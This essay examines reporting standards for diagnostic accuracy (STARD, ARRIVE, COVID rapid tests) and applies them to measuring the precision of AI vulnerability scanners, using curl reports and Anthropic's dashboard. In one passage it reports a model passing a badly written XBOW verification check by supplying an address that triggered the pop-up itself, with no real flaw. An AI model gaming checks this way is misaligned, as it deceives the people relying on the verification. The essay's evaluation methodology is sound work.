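A journal can test the effect of a reporting requirement by imposing it on a random half of its authors. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines*, did this at *PLOS ONE* with ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal experiments. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015 to two groups. Authors in one group were emailed that their manuscript could not advance until they returned a completed checklist giving the page where they had addressed each item. The other group went through the usual process. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

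The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a manuscript belonged to, scored each one on 108 detailed questions, which the researchers grouped into 38 sub-items. No manuscript in either group complied fully. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant sub-items in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one sub-item.

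Only one sub-item improved significantly. The share of manuscripts describing how the animals lived, such as their food, light and temperature, rose from 52% to 74%. In both groups, 19% of manuscripts reported whether the people who measured the results were blind to the treatment. The checklist also slowed editorial handling, with manuscripts in that group spending a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

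The effect was probably small but not zero. The checklist group scored higher on 29 of the 38 sub-items and lower on six. The trial had enough manuscripts to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single sub-item, but would often miss a rise of five percentage points. For example, 7.5% of the checklist group explained how they had chosen the number of animals, compared with 3.5% of the others.

Two features of the trial limit what we can conclude from it about mandatory checklists. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and a manuscript went forward even if its authors ignored two requests. The authors had also finished their experiments before they heard of the requirement. A rule in force for years might influence how researchers plan a study, and a four-month trial could not detect that. The trial does show that asking authors to fill in a form, with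 no further checks, changes very little in the published article.

### The items that stay missing

The table below compares six items in the pooled evaluations by Korevaar and colleagues, their later sample, and Stahl's sample from *Radiology*. The first column gives the median across evaluations.

| What authors reported | Pooled evaluations, articles up to 2010 | Twelve journals, 2012 | *Radiology*, 2019 |
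|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a confidence interval | 56% | 66% | 100% |
| Whether those reading the test were blinded | 43% | 58% | 78% |
| Whether those judging the reference standard were blinded | 23% | 37% | 37% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 69% | 22% |
| Cross-tabulation of results | 65% | 82% | 11% |
| Harm from the testing | 7% | 11% | 7% |

The sharp drop in cross-tabulation is almost certainly due to stricter scoring. Stahl and colleagues found the table in only 5% of *Radiology* articles from 2015, and authors are unlikely to have nearly stopped printing it within three years. Even within the pooled evaluations, the figure for this item ranged from 2% to 99%. The item on indeterminate results has a similar problem, because the 2003 list combined them with missing data and outliers and the 2015 list did not.

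Articles report the reference standard poorly. Six items apply to both the test and the reference standard, and Korevaar and colleagues found in each of their two studies that articles described the test better on all six. Stahl and colleagues found the same on four. In the 2012 sample, 99% of articles gave technical details of the test, but only 67% gave them for the reference standard. Authors naturally write most about the new method they are evaluating, but a reader who knows little about the reference standard can't tell whether an apparent false alarm was an error in the test or in the reference standard.

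Articles also often omit items that require planning. Even in 2019, only 11% of the *Radiology* articles explained their sample size and 19% gave a registration number. An author who reads the checklist on the day of submission can still draw a flow diagram, but can no longer register the study or calculate its sample size in advance.

Some omissions are less serious than they look. Most imaging tests cause no significant harm, and the reproducibility of an established reference standard may already be well known. Korevaar and colleagues suggest that the lowest-scoring items do not always apply. Even so, an author could write in one sentence that no patient was harmed, so that readers would not have to guess.

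### Whether fuller reporting reduced bias

STARD's first purpose was to let readers see bias, but its designers also hoped that authors who had to describe their methods would choose better ones. There is little sign that they did. Lijmer and colleagues found that accuracy was most inflated in studies that compared patients known to be ill with a separate group of controls. Articles in the twelve journals became more complete between 2000 and 2012, but the share of studies that used this design stayed about the same, at 27% in 2000, 32% in 2004 and 31% in 2012.

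These studies were also the worst reported. In 2012 they reported an average of 12.1 of the 25 items, compared with 16.8 for studies that recruited all patients in the same way. This made it harder for readers to recognise the weakest designs.

An article can also report an item and still reveal poor practice. *Quality and Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in TB, HIV and Malaria* applies both STARD and QUADAS, a tool for judging study quality, to the same studies. More than 90% of them reported how the researchers carried out the reference test, but fewer than 25% did so adequately and clearly. An adherence score would credit nearly all of these studies for the item.

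There is even less evidence on overstatement. If poor reporting hid inflated results, articles with low STARD scores should show higher accuracy than articles with high scores. One of the evaluations that Korevaar and colleagues reviewed tested for this and found no significant link between adherence and pooled sensitivity and specificity. A single evaluation can't settle the question, particularly since an adherence score gives the same weight to using the word "accuracy" in the title as to reporting how missing patients were handled. Lijmer and colleagues did find higher accuracy where particular descriptions were missing, so a few of the items may be much more useful than the rest for spotting inflated results.

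Even complete reports help only if readers use them. People who write systematic reviews of diagnostic tests are probably the most careful readers of accuracy studies. Yet among 65 such reviews, 47 discussed the results of their quality assessment, but only six linked those results to their conclusions.

### COVID-19 rapid tests

Most of the evidence on STARD comes from journals, where editors and reviewers check papers before publication. Rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 came with package inserts in which the manufacturers themselves reported sensitivity and specificity, and people relied on those figures when deciding whether to visit relatives or go to work. An AI company's launch post is more like a package insert than a journal article, because the company publishes its own results.

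*Accuracy of package inserts of SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen tests* (Bigio, MacLean and colleagues, 2023) compared the makers' figures with those from a systematic review of published studies. On average, the tests detected 12 fewer of every 100 infected people than the makers claimed. Specificity, which determines the rate of false alarms, differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The makers therefore understated how often the tests miss infections, which matters most to someone who takes a negative result as permission to go out.

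Individual tests could be much worse. *Performance of Seven SARS-CoV-2 Self-Tests Based on Saliva, Anterior Nasal and Nasopharyngeal* describes an evaluation at a busy testing site, among people with symptoms or a known contact with an infected person. Only one of the seven tests exceeded 80% sensitivity, and it used a swab from deep in the nose. The best saliva test detected only 54% of infections among patients with the most virus, although its maker had declared a high sensitivity.

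Much of the gap could come from spectrum bias, even if the makers invented nothing. *Role of population and test characteristics in antigen-based SARS-CoV-2 diagnosis, Czechia* analyses a registry of 346,000 rapid tests, each paired with a laboratory PCR test within three days. Average sensitivity was 72.4%, but 84.8% in people with symptoms and 57.1% in people without. A company that tried its product only on people with symptoms could truthfully report a sensitivity of 85%. If half of the infected people who later used it had no symptoms, it would detect about 71% of infections.

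An expert could have anticipated this drop from a STARD-style description of the patients. Finding out how large it was for a particular product would have required a new measurement on the right people. The Czech figures are also limited because they exclude everyone who had no PCR test, and those people may differ from the rest.

Bigio and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to demand better reporting of accuracy in package inserts, and policy makers to insist on independent validation data. Such validation is feasible even for a large and fast-growing market. Between September 2020 and April 2021, Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests*, compared 122 tests that already carried the European conformity mark. In the Czech registry, tests on the World Health Organization's emergency use list were significantly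 more sensitive, so approval by an outside body was some evidence of quality.

### When a checklist changed behaviour

More than 200 journals endorsed STARD. According to Korevaar and Cohen (2015), in *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, its supporters thought major improvements would follow automatically. But endorsement often amounted to a line in the instructions to authors, and not every journal included one. Of 341 journals, 24% mentioned STARD in their instructions in 2017 and 33% in 2022.

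Reporting improved more reliably where somebody checked it and could hold up publication. Hair and colleagues contrast their result with that of ten *Nature* journals, which required a checklist at the first revision and whose reporting improved significantly more than that of comparable journals. They also cite earlier work in which checking manuscripts against a guideline during peer review led to better reports. The *Nature* comparison was not randomised, but together with the trial it suggests that checking reports matters more than having a checklist completed. An AI company that publishes its own announcement has no editor, so a regulator, a large customer or an outside evaluator would have to check it.

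Reporting improved most on concrete items. Anyone can easily see whether an article contains a flow diagram, and a sentence on the animals' food and lighting is easy to add. Vaguer items are hard to enforce because even trained people disagree about whether an article meets them. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, assessors agreed almost perfectly on whether a title named the species, but no better than chance on whether the article specified the unit of analysis for a statistical test. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter guidelines, with items tested for agreement between assessors before anyone has to follow them.

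Authors also need to know the requirements before they begin. Korevaar and colleagues advise researchers to consult STARD when they design a study, since some of the information STARD requires exists only if someone planned to record it. Similarly, a team searching software for flaws can count its attempts and rejected reports during the search, but may be unable to reconstruct those counts when it prepares its announcement.

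## Who decides that a reported vulnerability is real

Anyone who reports a software vulnerability makes two claims. The first is about how the program behaves, for example that it crashes when it opens a certain file. The second is that this behaviour lets an attacker do something the software's owner meant to prevent. Anyone can test the first claim by running the program, but testing the second requires knowing what the owner intended, which many projects have never written down. Software therefore has no equivalent of the biopsy that researchers can often rely on when they study a medical test.

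In practice, the reference standard for a vulnerability is the verdict of an automatic check, the model itself, a hired security firm or the software's maintainer. These verdicts can differ so widely on the same findings that a precision figure means little unless readers know which one was used.

### Automatic checks

AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it misuses memory, automatically checks for one kind of flaw. The security company XBOW has built checks for several others. Dolan-Gavitt explained in an August 2025 conference talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, that XBOW's engineers hid a random string where no outsider should be able to read it, then set a model to attack the software. If the model returned the string, it had got past the software's defences, since it could hardly have guessed the string. For flaws that expose no secret, the model had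 to supply evidence that ordinary, non-AI code could replay.

These checks are good at establishing that something happened, but they have three weaknesses. First, they can't distinguish flaws from intended behaviour. Some home storage devices let users read any file by design, so a model can retrieve the hidden string from one of them without finding a vulnerability. Second, a model can pass a badly written check without finding a flaw. One of XBOW's checks opened a web address supplied by the model and looked for a pop-up message, which was meant to show that the website would run an attacker's script. The model supplied an address that was itself a command to show the pop-up, so the check passed even though the website had no flaw. Third, some flaws are hard to check for automatically, such as mistakes in the rules about which users may see which records.

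A stricter check may also reject more real flaws. To confirm that an attacker can read files on a server, XBOW could accept any request that returned one well-known system file, or it could require a script that fetched whichever file the checker named. Dolan-Gavitt expected the lenient version to produce more false alarms and the strict one to miss more flaws. A developer who reports that every finding passed an automatic check therefore also needs to state what evidence the check accepted.

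A genuine crash may not be a vulnerability. The disclosure policy of curl, the data-transfer tool that Mythos scanned in May 2026, usually treats a crash that a malicious server can cause as an ordinary bug if it has no worse effect. Such a server can already do similar harm by stalling or sending endless data. Carlini and colleagues wrote that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from hallucinated ones, but even if it does, some of the real bugs will not be vulnerabilities.

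### The model as its own judge

Developers often have a model check its own findings because this is much cheaper than paying people to do it. In 2025 Dolan-Gavitt found that self-checking produced very high false positive rates, even when the model could run commands to test its findings. In one case a model concluded that it had read a server's password file, but because of a mistake with quotation marks it had read the password file on its own machine.

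Models have improved since then, but they still have trouble telling a bug from a vulnerability. The Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the scan's notes on method, this confirmation came only from the model, which had checked each candidate a second time against the source code. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the project's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, of low severity. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug.

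A model makes fewer of these mistakes if it has access to the maintainers' rules. The day after Stenberg's post, the software developer Andrew Nesbitt ran AI scanners on curl and found that they read and applied its disclosure policy. In one case, described in *Not a Security Issue* (2026), a scanner produced a crash that AddressSanitizer confirmed, but filed it as an ordinary bug because an attacker would first have needed control over the user's commands or settings. Nesbitt saw less noise than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy, though he gave no counts.

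The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, prepared in a similar way before scanning 230 code repositories with Mythos 5 in August 2026. Seventy-five of its project committees wrote threat models, which describe what a piece of software must withstand and what it trusts by design. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) mentions low levels of false positives but gives no rate.

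Giving the model the project's written rules is sensible and shouldn't count as cheating, but it raises precision partly by revealing how the judge will decide. The developer needs to disclose what the model was given, because a customer who runs the same model on a project without written rules should expect more false alarms.

### The maintainer

Maintainers know best what their software is supposed to do. Nesbitt shows why this matters with two functions that don't behave as documented. One should return an empty value when something goes wrong but raises an error instead, which is a bug. The other should make text safe to display on a web page but doesn't, which is a vulnerability because other programmers relied on the documented behavior for their security. AI scanners often flag mismatches like these.

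But maintainers consider more than the facts of the flaw. Stenberg explains in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that curl runs in around thirty billion installations, so each new CVE record, the public catalogue entry for a vulnerability, creates work for security teams worldwide. Curl's team therefore withholds a record when it considers an attack so unlikely that a warning would do more harm than good. This policy is reasonable for protecting users but too strict as a measure of what a model can do, because a subtle error that no attacker is likely to exploit may be just as hard to find as a dangerous one.

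A reporter who disagrees with the maintainers' decision can appeal. In December 2025 curl's team fixed an error in how the program checks a website's certificate but refused to issue a CVE record, because an attack would have needed a series of unlikely conditions. The reporter took the case to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, and in June 2026 MITRE upheld the refusal. Both sides agreed that the error was real and disagreed only about whether it was a vulnerability. Appeals offer some protection against maintainers who dismiss reports unfairly, but this case took more than four months, and MITRE gave no reasoning beyond its agreement with curl.

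### Forty-five reports to curl

At the end of October 2026, curl's maintainers enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November they received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The service rated 44 of them low and one medium. Each came with a reproducer, a file or script meant to demonstrate the problem. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg gives the maintainers' initial verdicts, and the table compares them with the verdicts on the May scan.

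| Maintainers' verdict | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Plainly wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |
| Precision, counting only vulnerabilities | 20% | 11% |
| Precision, counting any real defect | 40% | 91% |

The November scan looks worse than the May scan if only vulnerabilities count, but far better if any real defect counts. Five findings are too few for a serious comparison, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on what the judge is asked to decide. Both November figures are correct. The 91% that were real defects is the relevant figure for whether the model invents problems, while the 11% that were vulnerabilities is more useful for deciding whether to wake a security team at night.

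One of the 45 reports was plainly wrong. Its proposed fix would have replaced curl's correct method with one that introduced the vulnerability the report described. That low rate fits Stenberg's observation that made-up AI reports, once a serious problem for maintainers, practically disappeared in spring 2026. He considered the batch high in quality but said that far too many bugs were labeled as vulnerabilities.

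The acceptance rate was low partly because curl had recently begun to raise its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so more of the far-fetched cases now count as ordinary bugs. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings low, so nearly all of them were close to the threshold that curl had changed. If ten of the 36 ordinary bugs would have met the old requirements, precision would have been 33% instead of 11%. About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch, but the stricter requirements make the two figures hard to compare.

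An acceptance rate of 11% is not unusual for curl, either. In an earlier post, *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, written when the project was 24 years old, Stenberg counted 129 reports over two years, of which the team had accepted 17, or 13%. The judges can also agree quickly on a serious flaw. Stenberg describes how, in September, before curl enrolled, its team confirmed within hours a high-severity flaw that an Anthropic researcher had found with the same service.

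The 91% leaves out 23 other problems listed in the November email, which the service itself classed as ordinary bugs. The maintainers had not yet examined them when Stenberg published his figures. If any real defect counts as a success, these belong in the total too. The share of real defects among all 68 items could then be anywhere from 60% to 94%, depending on how many of the 23 are real.

### What a "true positive" includes

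Anthropic can't wait for maintainers to judge most of the flaws its models find before it publishes a figure. It pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings, decide whether they are real, rate their severity and write reports for the maintainers. The firms come to the findings fresh and can catch mistakes that an automatic check would miss. But they usually know less about a project than its maintainers do, and they work for the company whose model they are judging.

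On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2% for the findings that firms had reviewed by 2 November. This rate includes duplicates, which are real flaws that someone had already reported. It also includes "won't fix" findings, which are real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to act on, perhaps because they lie outside the project's threat model or in code that is rarely reachable.

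Anthropic gives timing as its reason. The firms tell it how many flaws they have confirmed, but it learns whether a maintainer plans to fix a flaw only after the maintainer has assessed the report. It also acknowledges that a firm may sometimes get a verdict wrong, and recommends the number of patches as a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

This is a fair reason for publishing the firms' verdicts first. Whether the rate should include duplicates depends on what it is supposed to measure. A model that independently finds a known flaw shows that it can detect flaws of that kind, but the finding doesn't improve anyone's security. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

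Including flaws outside a project's threat model makes a bigger difference, because curl's maintainers would call those ordinary bugs. Most of the 36 ordinary bugs in the November scan would probably count as true positives under Anthropic's definition. The 94.2% is therefore closer in meaning to curl's 91% than to its 11%, and it doesn't measure the share of findings that maintainers would recognise as vulnerabilities. Maintainers might still accept more than a tenth of the findings the firms approved, since the firms concentrate on findings rated high or critical and curl's batch had none.

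Maintainers have responded to thousands of Anthropic's reports, so the company could now publish a second rate alongside the first. It could also count duplicates and "won't fix" findings separately.

### Disagreement over severity

Judges who agree that a flaw is real may still disagree about its severity. In April 2026, Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. On the company's November dashboard, the ratings matched for 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Agreement was much lower for the 302 findings in the November sample that the model rated critical, the highest rating. The firms kept that rating for 170 of them (56%), lowered 110 to high, and lowered 22 to medium or low.

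The overall agreement also looks better than it should because of how findings enter the sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity, so 69% of the real findings kept a high or critical rating. In the November sample, the firms kept a high or critical rating for 1,373 of the 1,430 findings that the model had rated that way, or 96%.

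The rise from 69% to 96% in under six months probably comes from how the November sample was selected, though newer models may also rate severity better. The sample contains only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, the public record of what it has reported to maintainers or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to high and critical findings, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to reach the ledger, and many of the disagreements would be missing from the sample.

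Maintainers disagreed with the model far more often. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared severity ratings for the ledger entries that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

| Second judge | Findings | High or critical, according to the model | High or critical, according to the second judge |
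|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, May 2026 | 1,752 | 100% | 62.4% |
| Firms, November 2026 | 1,868 | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| Maintainers, September 2026 | not stated | 91.5% | 51.3% |

VulnCheck has a commercial interest in doubts about other people's severity ratings, and Garrity's reading of the ledger isn't always sound. He questioned Anthropic's true positive rate partly because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawn finding may still be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when someone else already knew of the flaw, or when an edit to the details creates a new entry.

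The public record supports the direction of Garrity's severity result. On 2 November the dashboard listed 95 published CVE records with severity labels, of which 52 (55%) were high or critical. This is only a partial check, because Anthropic does not state on the list whose ratings these are and the set had grown since September, but 55% is much closer to the maintainers' 51.3% than to the model's 91.5%. Garrity gave no sample size, but even with only 100 findings, the 40-point gap between the model's figure and the maintainers' would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

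The 89% and the 51.3% are compatible because they come from different samples and measure different things. The contractors reviewed reports that Anthropic had selected as the most severe, before any maintainer had seen them. The 89% is the share of those reports that they rated exactly as the model did. Garrity's sample contains only findings that a maintainer rated, usually in a published security advisory, and his figures are the shares that each side placed in the top two categories. A maintainer who rejects a report outright normally gives it no rating, so the sample omits rejected reports, and counting them would lower the maintainers' 51.3% further. Maintainers who publish advisories may also be stricter or more lenient than the rest, but nobody has measured which.

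Anthropic attributes the disagreement to project-specific rules that the model can't see when it rates a flaw. The raters may also have used different scales, which can lead two experts who agree on every fact about a flaw to rate it differently. In June, Garrity (2026) complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gave severity labels without the measurements behind them. Many security teams use CVSS, a scoring system that combines factors such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network. The curl project refuses to use it. Stenberg argues that CVSS tends to give network software high scores and doesn't account for whether a flaw affects only a few users.

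A second judge who has seen the first judge's rating tends to follow it in doubtful cases, which is called review bias. Anthropic's model records its severity rating on the report before a firm reviews the finding, and the company doesn't state whether reviewers see that rating. If they do, review bias may account for some of the 88% agreement.

### What to disclose about the judge

A developer who publishes a count of vulnerabilities should say who judged them and who paid for the judging. If there were several judges, the developer should give a separate count for each. The developer should also state the question the judge answered, since "Does the program crash?", "Is this a vulnerability under the project's policy?" and "Is it new?" can have different answers for the same finding. If the answer depends on a written policy, the developer should give the policy's date, because a project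 can change its requirements within months, as curl did.

Separate counts of new vulnerabilities, duplicates, ordinary bugs and false alarms are more useful than a single rate because readers can use them to calculate whichever precision they need. For severity, the developer should follow the FDA's advice on tests without a perfect reference standard and report agreement with a named judge instead of accuracy. The developer should also state how many findings were compared, how they were selected, what scale was used and whether the judge had seen the model's rating.

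Two sentences would be enough to report all of this for the November scan. Anthropic's service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl and rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. Curl's maintainers, who knew where the reports came from and had recently raised their requirements, accepted five, all as low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and four not to be defects.

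## Precision when only some findings have been checked

AI models now produce candidate software flaws far faster than people can check them, and security firms and maintainers can judge only the ones they receive. Published precision figures for large searches are therefore based on only some of the findings. Partial checking is also a problem in medicine, where the unchecked cases are usually patients with negative tests, which distorts sensitivity. In a search for software flaws, it can distort precision instead, because the unchecked cases are positives that nobody has yet confirmed or rejected.

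### What happened to 37,966 candidates

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, according to its dashboard for open-source software. The dashboard's glossary defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before triage. Some candidates are reviewed by one of six outside security firms, and Anthropic or the firm reports the real ones to the maintainers. Anthropic sends others directly to the maintainers without that review, sometimes because they have asked for unfiltered reports. The table arranges the counts as a STARD flow diagram would, assuming no candidate took both routes.

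| Stage | Reviewed by a firm | Sent directly to maintainers | Neither so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,376 | 3,225 | 28,365 | 37,966 |
| Rejected by a firm | 367 | – | – | 367 |
| Confirmed by a firm | 6,009 | – | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,862 | 3,225 | 0 | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | not stated | not stated | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | not stated | not stated | – | 629 |

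The dashboard's true positive rate of 94.2% (6,009 out of 6,376) covers only the findings that a firm reviewed. Anthropic sent 63% of its reports directly to maintainers without this review, and according to the dashboard, these may contain false positives. A maintainer who receives one can't assume that it has a 94% chance of being real. No firm or maintainer has yet judged the 28,365 candidates in the fourth column, which make up three-quarters of the total.

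The last two rows add little information about precision. A maintainer can answer a report without agreeing with it. A patch is much better evidence that a flaw was real, but maintainers have patched only 12% of the reported findings, and many of the others may still be waiting for a patch. Anthropic also has a backlog, with 4,147 of the firms' confirmed findings not yet reported, and it gives limited capacity as a reason.

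Still, the dashboard addresses much of the criticism in April that Anthropic had published no false positive rate. Readers can now see how many findings the firms reviewed and how many they confirmed, work out that the firms rejected 5.8%, and read what Anthropic counts as real. In April the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities rested on 198 manual reviews. Outside firms have now confirmed 6,009 findings, though not all of those are severe or new. The dashboard also compares well with early reporting in medicine, where few diagnostic accuracy studies included a flow diagram in the first years after STARD.

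### Between 16% and 99%

The precision of all the candidates depends on the ones that no firm has reviewed. If the firms have confirmed *c* candidates and rejected *r*, and a share *q* of the *u* unreviewed candidates are real, then

precision = (*c* + *qu*) / (*c* + *r* + *u*)

Here *c* is 6,009, *r* is 367 and *u* is 31,590, which includes the findings Anthropic sent directly to maintainers. Precision is 16% if none of the unreviewed candidates are real and 99% if all of them are. Neither extreme is believable, but the firms' verdicts alone can't rule out any value between them. Even if all 629 patched findings were among those sent directly, counting them as real would raise the lower limit only to 17%.

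To narrow the range, we need to know how the reviewed candidates differ from the rest. One difference is severity, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look high or critical. In May 2026, the model had rated 27% of its candidates high or critical. In the dashboard's November comparison of severity ratings, the share was 77%. That sample may not be typical of everything the firms reviewed, but they evidently see far more serious-looking findings than they would in a random sample.

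This selection could bias the precision figure in either direction. A model may gather more evidence before it calls a flaw critical, which would make the milder candidates less reliable. Or its claims of critical flaws may be exaggerated more often. If 94% of the serious-looking candidates were real and 60% of the others were, overall precision would be 69%. If 97% of the others were real, overall precision would be 96%.

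Two pieces of evidence suggest that the less severe candidates are not much less likely to be real. First, by May reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Subtracting these from the November totals leaves about 4,600 reviews that were either more recent or of less serious findings, and about 96% of them confirmed the finding. The subtraction is approximate because Anthropic had reviewed a few of the 1,752 itself, and newer models may have produced some of the later candidates. Second, curl's maintainers checked every November report and found real defects behind 91% of them. The scanner had rated nearly all of these reports low, and the firms see such findings least often, but there were only 45 reports, all on a single project.

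Checking the easiest findings first would be more worrying, because it would probably make precision look too high. A reviewer can often reproduce a crash quickly but may need days to settle a suspicion based only on reading the code. The firms would then confirm most of the easy cases and leave the doubtful ones in the queue. Anthropic doesn't state whether the firms work this way.

Candidates differ in how much evidence comes with them. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) tests AI agents on code that connects Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, to libraries written in other languages. When the agents had no instructions on triage, between 17% and 51% of their reports met the researchers' rules for a report that a maintainer could accept as filed. With such instructions, 74% to 81% did. The researchers classed none of the reports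 from one of the two models as false. The usual problem was missing evidence. When that model had no guidance at all, 51 of its 87 reports had no stored output to support them.

An unsupported report may therefore be true, but someone has to check it. The Rust results also show that precision depends on when the candidates are counted. A developer whose model discards weak candidates before the count will report higher precision than one whose model lists everything, even if both confirm the same flaws. In the Rust test, the triage instructions did not help the agents find more defects. One model found 18 defects that were not already public when given only those instructions, compared with 32 when given no guidance.

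### The projection of May 2026

In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that its model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,094, or 62.4%, to be both real and serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202, including those nobody had checked, and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

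The calculation assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings are real and serious at the same rate as the 1,752 checked ones. If the checked findings had been a random sample, that assumption would be safe, and sampling error alone would put the true number between about 3,750 and 4,000. Without the assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544. For example, if 40% of the unchecked findings were real and serious, the total would be about 2,900.

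Anthropic did not state how it chose the 1,752. If the reviewers started with the findings rated critical, the estimate might be too high, because a critical finding can drop one level and still count as serious, while a high one can't. The November comparison does not support this worry, since the firms kept a serious rating for 93% of the findings the model had rated critical and 97% of those it had rated high. But the comparison is a weak test, because it probably leaves out many downgraded findings.

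The projection could also be too low, because it ignores the 16,817 candidates that the model had rated medium or low. In the November comparison, the firms raised 38 of 438 such findings, or 9%, to high or critical. If half that share of the 16,817 were real and serious, the estimate would rise by more than 700 vulnerabilities. The 9% has the same weakness as the 62.4%, because Anthropic's priorities make an upgraded finding more likely to appear in the comparison.

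"Nearly 3,900" is therefore a reasonable central guess, but its uncertainty is much larger than the chance error. The figure also includes flaws that others had already reported. It is still considerably better than other figures in the same update, because readers can redo the open-source calculation with different assumptions. Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software, but did not say how many of their findings the partners had checked or rejected. Cloudflare, one of the partners, had found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but the update did not give the rate.

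### What a random sample would add

Anthropic could replace most of these assumptions with a measurement by reviewing a random sample of the 31,590 remaining candidates. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) did this for conventional scanners. It checked a random 360 of the 2,827 findings left after cleaning and removing duplicates, and judged 22.2% of them false (95% confidence interval 17.6% to 27.6%). Reviewing about one-eighth of the findings was therefore enough to estimate that about 500 to 780 of the 2,827 were false.

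Suppose the firms reviewed 400 candidates drawn at random from those no firm had yet seen. The table gives three possible results, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column combines the sample with the 6,376 verdicts the firms have already given.

| Confirmed, out of 400 | Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Precision over all 37,966 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% (45–55%) | 57% (53–61%) |
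| 320 | 80% (76–84%) | 82% (79–85%) |
| 380 | 95% (92–97%) | 95% (93–96%) |

Whatever the result, the uncertainty would shrink from 83 percentage points to 8 or fewer. This would add about 6% to the reviewing the firms have already done.

The sample would have to be drawn at random, and the firms would have to reach a verdict on the difficult cases too. If they confirmed 320 candidates, rejected 40 and could not decide on the other 40, the share of real flaws in the sample could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Dropping the undecided cases would hide that uncertainty, just as dropping indeterminate results does in a medical study. Mixing the sample into the firms' ordinary queue would also help, so that reviewers would not treat it differently.

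A single sample of 400 would not show whether precision differs between severe and mild findings, or between reports reviewed by firms and those sent directly to maintainers. Maintainers would probably benefit most from a separate sample of the direct reports. As of May, the model had rated only 175 of the 1,129 findings in direct reports high or critical, so a precision rate based mainly on severe findings may not apply to these reports.

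### Why specificity is hard to define for code

The term "false positive rate" has two meanings. It can mean the share of reports that are wrong, which is one minus precision. The satellite researchers' 22.2% and the 5.8% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's firms rejected are both rates of this kind. It can also mean the share of sound cases that a tool wrongly flags, which is one minus specificity. A random sample of candidates would supply only the first rate. Schneier and Lie were asking for the second when they complained that the public did not know how often Mythos flagged sound code.

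Specificity requires a count of sound cases that the tool correctly left alone. In medicine the natural unit to count is a patient, but code has no equivalent. Suppose a model raises ten false alarms, each in a different file, in a sound project with 1,000 files, 20,000 functions and 500,000 lines. Its specificity is 99% counted by file, 99.95% by function and 99.998% by line. A developer could choose whichever unit gave the highest figure.

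It is also hard to know that code is sound. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and conventional scanners on 20 web applications that contained 108 known vulnerabilities. One AI scanner, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, reported 114 findings, of which 85 matched a known vulnerability. Counting the other 29 as false alarms would give a precision of 75%. But the study also examined 15 unmatched findings that several of the tested scanners had reported and that Snyk's conventional scanner, Snyk Code, had missed. Thirteen were real, one was borderline and one was intended behaviour.

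All five authors work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code, and AI agents did the first two rounds of checking before an author made the final decision. The result is still fairly credible, because it counts against the authors' own product and they reproduced seven of the new vulnerabilities in the running applications. Several tools had agreed on the 15 findings, which is not typical, so the proportion of real flaws among the other unmatched findings is probably lower. Tal and colleagues rightly describe their precision figures as lower bounds.

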